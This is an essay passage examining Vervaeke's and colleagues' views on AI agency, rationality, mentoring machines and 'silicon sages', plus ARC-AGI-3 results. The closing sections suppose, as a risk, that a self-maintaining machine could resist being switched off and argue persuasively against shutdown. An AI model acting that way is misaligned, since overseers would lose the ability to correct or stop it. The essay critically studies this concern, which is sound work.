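This is an interesting argument about metaphysics, but a weak explanation of a quarrel in 2023. People used subject-predicate sentences long before then, including in the more cooperative debates that Hall says he remembers. Vervaeke suggests that religion used to counter this by putting relationships first, though he grants that it also contributed to the problem. Religious people have also fought many wars. The incentives Hall mentions are a simpler explanation. A researcher with a reputation to protect and an executive with a product to sell have reasons to fight,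 regardless of what they think about relations.

More practically, Henriques would ask both camps to see themselves as justifying beings in relationship with one another before they try to work out who is right. He had trained as a scientist to look for the position he could best defend, and in 1996 he realized that in doing so he was himself an example of what he was studying, an animal that gives reasons. He rejected the idea that this makes all systems of justification equally arbitrary. Later in the episode he said he wanted such systems to engage in "effective opponent process", correcting each other as the two branches of the autonomic nervous system do.

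Suppose a legislature is debating a bill that would make companies wait ninety days for government tests before releasing a powerful model. A startup founder says the delay will hold back medical research, and a safety researcher says one untested release could be catastrophic. If they took Henriques's advice, the founder might admit that her company will run out of money without a release this summer, and the researcher might admit that supporting a shorter wait would be embarrassing after ten years of warnings. They might then find that they both want testing and disagree mainly about its length. They could agree on thirty days, with more time for any model that does badly in the first tests. Each side's worry would then limit the other's, and the test results would decide which should count for more.

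The advice would not help them judge how likely a catastrophe is. They need evidence about the models for that, and either of them could have a selfish motive and still be right. The advice could also make the quarrel worse if each examined the other's motives instead of their own, since it is easy to throw out an insult like "You only oppose the bill because of your shares."

Hall accepts that this kind of change is hard to spread. He doubts that any document on AI regulation could persuade everyone who read it, and says that people have to change through close relationships. He says that Altman, like everyone else, will need to learn to be a better friend. He notes that Jesus had only twelve disciples. Vervaeke replies that Christianity later spread through a network of home churches. He says that the internet and "a proper use of the AI" could now combine intimacy with large scale, but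 does not explain what that use would be.

Legislatures exist partly because people who distrust each other still have to make decisions together, and they cannot wait for everyone to become better friends. Rutt told Henriques that a vote is a way to avoid a fistfight. Rutt also thinks the US Congress knows little or nothing about the risks of AGI, so voting alone does not ensure a wise decision. Henriques's advice could improve the debate before the vote, especially if legislators applied it to their own reasons first.

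## Could an AI become an agent or a sage?

Vervaeke thinks people could build a machine that is an agent, and perhaps even a sage, but that no language model of the present kind will become either. In *AI*, a video essay made soon after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, Vervaeke (2023) called the moment a *kairos*, a turning point that demands a decision.

### What language models have and what they lack

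In *John Vervaeke Live Q and A 2023 04 16*, held the day before Vervaeke hoped to record the essay, a viewer asked him whether GPT-4 was doing relevance realization. He answered that it partly was and partly imitated the human kind. The network compresses its data but stays sensitive to particulars, one of the opposed pairs in his 2012 theory, and it constantly predicts. But it predicts only text, and people have already put their judgments of relevance into text. "Umbrella" often appears near "rain" because people care about staying dry, so a model that learns which words go together also picks up what matters to people. Human trainers then steer it toward better answers.

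He also denied that its intelligence was general. A person's score on one mental test predicts their scores on others, but GPT-4 could excel at a law exam and then summarize one of his talks at what he and another academic considered the level of a mediocre high-school student. This was fair evidence about one model in 2023, but it did not show a limit on language models in general. According to the description of Vervaeke's lecture in *What AI Can Never Be* (2025), language models do show forms of generalized intelligence, although one part of the lecture is headed "LLMs and the Illusion of Generalization".

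Vervaeke's other complaint, which does not depend on test scores, is that GPT-4 did not care that it made up facts. He distinguishes intelligence, which solves problems, from rationality, which is the use of intelligence to catch one's own self-deception. Any intelligent being needs rationality, because intelligence works by ignoring almost everything and will sometimes ignore the wrong things. A detective who fixes on one suspect, for example, may overlook the evidence against another. If she is rational, she goes back over the case because she cares who did it.

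A machine can sometimes correct itself without caring. R3Con corrected its record of the captain in *Dracula* without caring what happened to him, but its designers had planned the second reading that led to the correction. Caring would give a machine a reason to look again when nobody had planned for it to.

### Thresholds instead of forecasts

Vervaeke makes no predictions about AI because he thinks people are bad at extrapolating exponential trends. He speaks instead of thresholds, points at which people must choose what to build. He described them about ten months later in Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, a discussion with the philosopher D. C. Schindler and the icon carver Jonathan Pageau.

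The main choice is whether to make machines rational. Vervaeke thinks this would require them to care about truth, which in his theory only a self-maintaining being can do. People could decide against it because of the cost, but their increasingly powerful machines would then be unable to correct themselves properly. Another choice is whether to give machines bodies. Vervaeke worried that the pornography industry and the military would be the main forces behind this, according to a viewer's notes on the blog New Savanna.

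Vervaeke also argues that rational machines would need one another. No single design can suit every environment, so he expects many kinds, which would have to recognize and correct each other as members of a culture do. This argument comes from the philosopher Hegel. When a viewer asked in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A 2023 05 28* whether such machines would have to evolve over generations, like animals, Vervaeke replied that they could change through learning and culture, as people have for thousands of years with little biological change.

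Pageau doubted that anyone would be choosing. Companies are racing one another, and he pointed out that Elon Musk had warned of AI's dangers and then built his own. Vervaeke answered that people inside the companies were listening to him, and that unreliable machines would lose their owners so much money that the owners would want machines capable of caring self-correction. The second point doesn't show that owners would want machines that care, since a bank that loses money to an unreliable program can reduce errors with better tests and human checks.

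### Raising machines instead of programming them

"Don't try and code into them rules and values," Vervaeke says in the essay, according to New Savanna. In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, he gives one reason, drawing on the philosopher Harold Brown. Following the rule "be kind" means one thing with a child and another with a student or a stranger. Adding more rules brings back the frame problem, so at some point a person must simply have good judgment. His other reason is that a machine able to remake itself could outgrow whatever its makers had programmed.

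Vervaeke proposes to raise such machines as people raise children. He developed this idea with the editor Sean Coyne in *Mentoring the Machines*, a book planned in four parts. He told the podcast Into the Impossible that parents have no guarantees, but they can help a child care about what is true and good for its own sake. Mentors also have to set an example. Engineers could take intelligence from the ordinary people whose writing they collected, but wisdom is rarer, so people would have to become wiser before they could pass it on.

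The choice between coding and mentoring leaves out much of what engineers already do. Vervaeke himself says that nobody programs these systems the old way anymore, because they organize themselves as they learn. A model can learn what is kind from thousands of examples, without a rule for each case. This answers Brown's problem fairly well but not Vervaeke's second worry, since a machine that learned to act kindly might still stop once it could change itself.

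### Silicon sages

Vervaeke's hopes for these machines rest on a chain of reasoning:

1. A machine that truly cared about truth would want to know reality as it is.
2. It would find that reality always exceeds what it knows, however intelligent it becomes, and so it would become humble.
3. With enough care for the true, the good and the beautiful, it might become enlightened.
4. Enlightened beings help others to become enlightened, so it would help people.

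He calls such machines silicon sages, a name he chose to discourage people from worshiping them as gods. His advice is "don't align them to us" but to God, by which he means whatever is most real, not a supernatural person.

He sees three possible results. The machines may become enlightened and teach people to do the same. They may fail, which would show what is special about human beings. Or they may become enlightened and leave, like the AI in the film *Her*. He thinks the last is the least likely, because past sages stayed and helped.

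The joke points to the fourth step, which is the weakest. Vervaeke's examples are Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha. People remember them as sages partly because they helped others, so the examples are partly selected for helpfulness. They were also humans raised by other humans. Even if every wise person has been compassionate, we can infer little from that about a wise machine, which would not be human and would not have had a childhood.

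### Four kinds of knowing

In the 2025 lecture, Vervaeke uses four kinds of knowing to ask what present AI is missing. A lifeguard, for example, needs all four. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of facts she can state, such as that a drowning swimmer often cannot shout. Procedural knowledge is skill, such as knowing how to tow someone to the edge. Perspectival knowledge is knowing what a situation is like from within it, so that one motionless head stands out to her in a crowded pool. Participatory knowledge comes from being a certain kind of person in a certain kind of place. Because she is the lifeguard, the pool is hers to watch over, and the swimmers treat her accordingly.

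On Into the Impossible, Vervaeke said that language models lack every kind of knowledge except the propositional, though people could in principle build machines with all four kinds. His claim is least convincing for procedural knowledge. He judges skills by their power, not their truth, and by that standard a model that writes working software has a skill. His claim is more convincing for participatory knowledge, because a chatbot playing a lifeguard in a story has failed nobody if a swimmer in the story drowns. The lecture's description emphasizes that these models lack embodiment, caring and participatory knowing.

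In the lecture, Vervaeke also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, reasonableness and wisdom. He describes the core of rationality as "caring about how you care". He sets reasonableness apart from rationality, and his 2023 essay suggests how they might differ. He said there that reason concerns "how we bind ourselves to ourselves and to each other", so a reasonable person would answer to other people as well as to her own standards. Wisdom has to bring a person's different selves into line across time, such as the man who wants a cigarette tonight and the same man at seventy. Vervaeke notes that merely knowing one should quit smoking is largely useless, so he thinks wisdom takes practice in all four kinds of knowing and that more information will not produce it.

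### Is agency a kind of computation?

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl, Djedovic, Vervaeke and Walsh give a stricter argument:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where nobody has settled which features of a situation matter. Chess is a "small world", because its rules define every legal move.
2. Before anyone can solve a problem by following rules, someone must frame it, by settling the goal, the possible actions and the features that matter.
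3. Rules cannot do all of this framing. The features that might matter form no fixed list and have no property in common, and any rules for choosing among them would need a frame of their own.
4. An algorithm, a finite set of instructions that a computer can carry out, works only within a frame that people have supplied, directly or through its training.
5. So no algorithm can completely capture the process of framing.
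6. Organisms do frame problems, because they must keep themselves alive and so have goals of their own.
7. So agency, and the thinking that grows out of it, are not computation at heart.

The word "completely" in the fifth step matters because organisms also miss features that turn out to be vital. An algorithm could therefore be imperfect and still frame problems as well as they do. It also doesn't need a full theory of relevance, since bacteria manage without one.

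The five authors anticipate this point and reply that a program may imitate relevance realization without doing it. Whether imitating something differs from doing it depends on what is imitated. Simulated rain doesn't wet the ground, but a simulated calculation gives a real answer. Picking out the facts that matter for a task seems more like calculation, because the result is equally useful whether the process is simulated or real. Having something at stake seems more like rain, because a program that simulates hunger doesn't need food.

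This argument applies only to "machines" in the sense of algorithms and the devices that run them. It therefore rules out any program on an ordinary computer as a sage, however powerful the program, but not an artifact that produces and repairs itself. Vervaeke made the same distinction when Schindler asked whether machines could ever get beyond calculating probabilities. He said that language models could not, but that he saw a real possibility for self-making systems.

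Schindler was not convinced, arguing that a living thing has a unity it receives from other living things, and that nobody can assemble that unity from parts. Vervaeke replied that airplanes really fly, although only animals flew before them. The comparison shows that people can sometimes reproduce a natural ability by other means. But engineers understood lift before they built good airplanes, and nobody has a comparable understanding of how to build something that lives.

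Jaeger takes a similar position in *Agency and the Cyborg Myth*, his July 2026 interview on Brain Inspired. He does not rule out a device with judgment of its own, but he says it would need a radically different design, with hardware that maintains and manufactures itself. He sees nobody actively working on this. In early 2024, Vervaeke said that some of his graduate students were trying to build self-sustaining chemical systems that solve problems. If they succeeded, the first artificial agent might resemble a bacterium more than a chatbot, and it might not be made of silicon.

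### A test in which the player must find the goal

The fourth step seems to imply that if algorithms can handle only problems that someone has defined for them, they should do badly when they have to discover what the problem is. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this with small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player tries moves and works out from the results how the game behaves and what counts as winning.

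When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) presented the test, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%, which looked like good evidence for the 2024 argument. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A system that cannot work out a goal would score far below even 70.3%.

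Vervaeke's best reply is that the model found a goal but did not set one. A designer had hidden a winning condition in each game, and the games are small worlds with a limited set of moves. The model could not decide that a game was not worth playing, whereas a child might put it down to feed the cat. He could add that adapting the setup raised the score by almost 30 points, which suggests that people were still doing some of the framing.

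This is a good reply, but it requires conceding a lot. The people who solved the games were also looking for a goal that someone else had hidden, and we would still say they turned an unclear problem into a clear one. Jaeger says his claim about algorithms is logical, not empirical, so no score could refute it. But then we can't use it to predict which tasks AI will fail at either. The remaining point is about whose goals a system serves, and a machine could do most human work without having any goals of its own.

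### Machines with something to lose

Giving machines goals of their own could set them against people. Suppose a self-maintaining machine needs river water to keep existing, and a drought strikes a town that needs the same water to survive. Caring about truth would help the machine measure the river accurately, but would not help it decide who should have the water. The machine would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, just as a paramecium swims away from poison.

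Vervaeke would answer that a sage cares about the good as well as the true. But then the machine's mentors have to make sure that its idea of the good includes the townspeople. That is very close to aligning it with us, which he wanted to avoid. Humility does not solve this problem, since a machine could be humble before the universe and still know that it understands the river better than the mayor does.

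He says that giving AI robotic bodies would make alignment harder by orders of magnitude, and he thinks powerful machines that care about nothing might kill people through indifference. But people face one less obstacle to limiting, testing and switching off a machine if it has no interest in its own survival.

The order of development makes this worse. In Vervaeke's theory, caring about truth grows out of caring for oneself, so a machine would have interests of its own before it had any wisdom. Children go through the same stage, but they are small and depend on their parents for years, while a machine might be stronger than its mentors from the start. It would be safer to begin with artificial agents as weak as bacteria and to stop if they did not come to care about others. This fits Vervaeke's idea of thresholds, but it works only if everyone stops, which brings back Pageau's worry about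 the race.

### What Henriques adds

Henriques and Vervaeke share much of the groundwork for Vervaeke's thesis, including relevance realization and the distinction between self-producing things and mere matter. In one joint episode, whose description Wayfarer posted, they also discuss "transjectivity", the idea that relevance lies in the relation between a creature and its world rather than in either alone. Their naturalism rules out any supernatural ingredient that a machine would have to lack. The silicon sages, the mentoring and the advice to align machines with what is most real come from Vervaeke alone. Henriques's hope, the third attractor, is for society as a whole.

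Henriques describes persons as givers of reasons. A sage would have to be a person in this sense, because people will ask it for its reasons. An artificial bacterium might be an agent, but it would not be a person and so could not be a sage. Language models are an odd case because they produce reasons fluently, which belongs to the plane of culture, but lack the life and mind that Henriques places beneath that plane.

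Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan and gives a reason. She shows that the reason is false, and the model produces another. A loan officer who did this would lose customers' trust and perhaps the job, but the model loses nothing, so it doesn't have to answer for the reasons it gives. Jaeger notes that companies keep a person "in the loop" to take the blame.

This supports Vervaeke's view that a genuine agent needs something at stake. But Henriques knows from his own field that people with something at stake also use reasons to defend themselves. A machine that could lose its existence might likewise become very good at arguing against being switched off. Its mentors would have to tell sound arguments from excuses, even when the machine argued better than they did.
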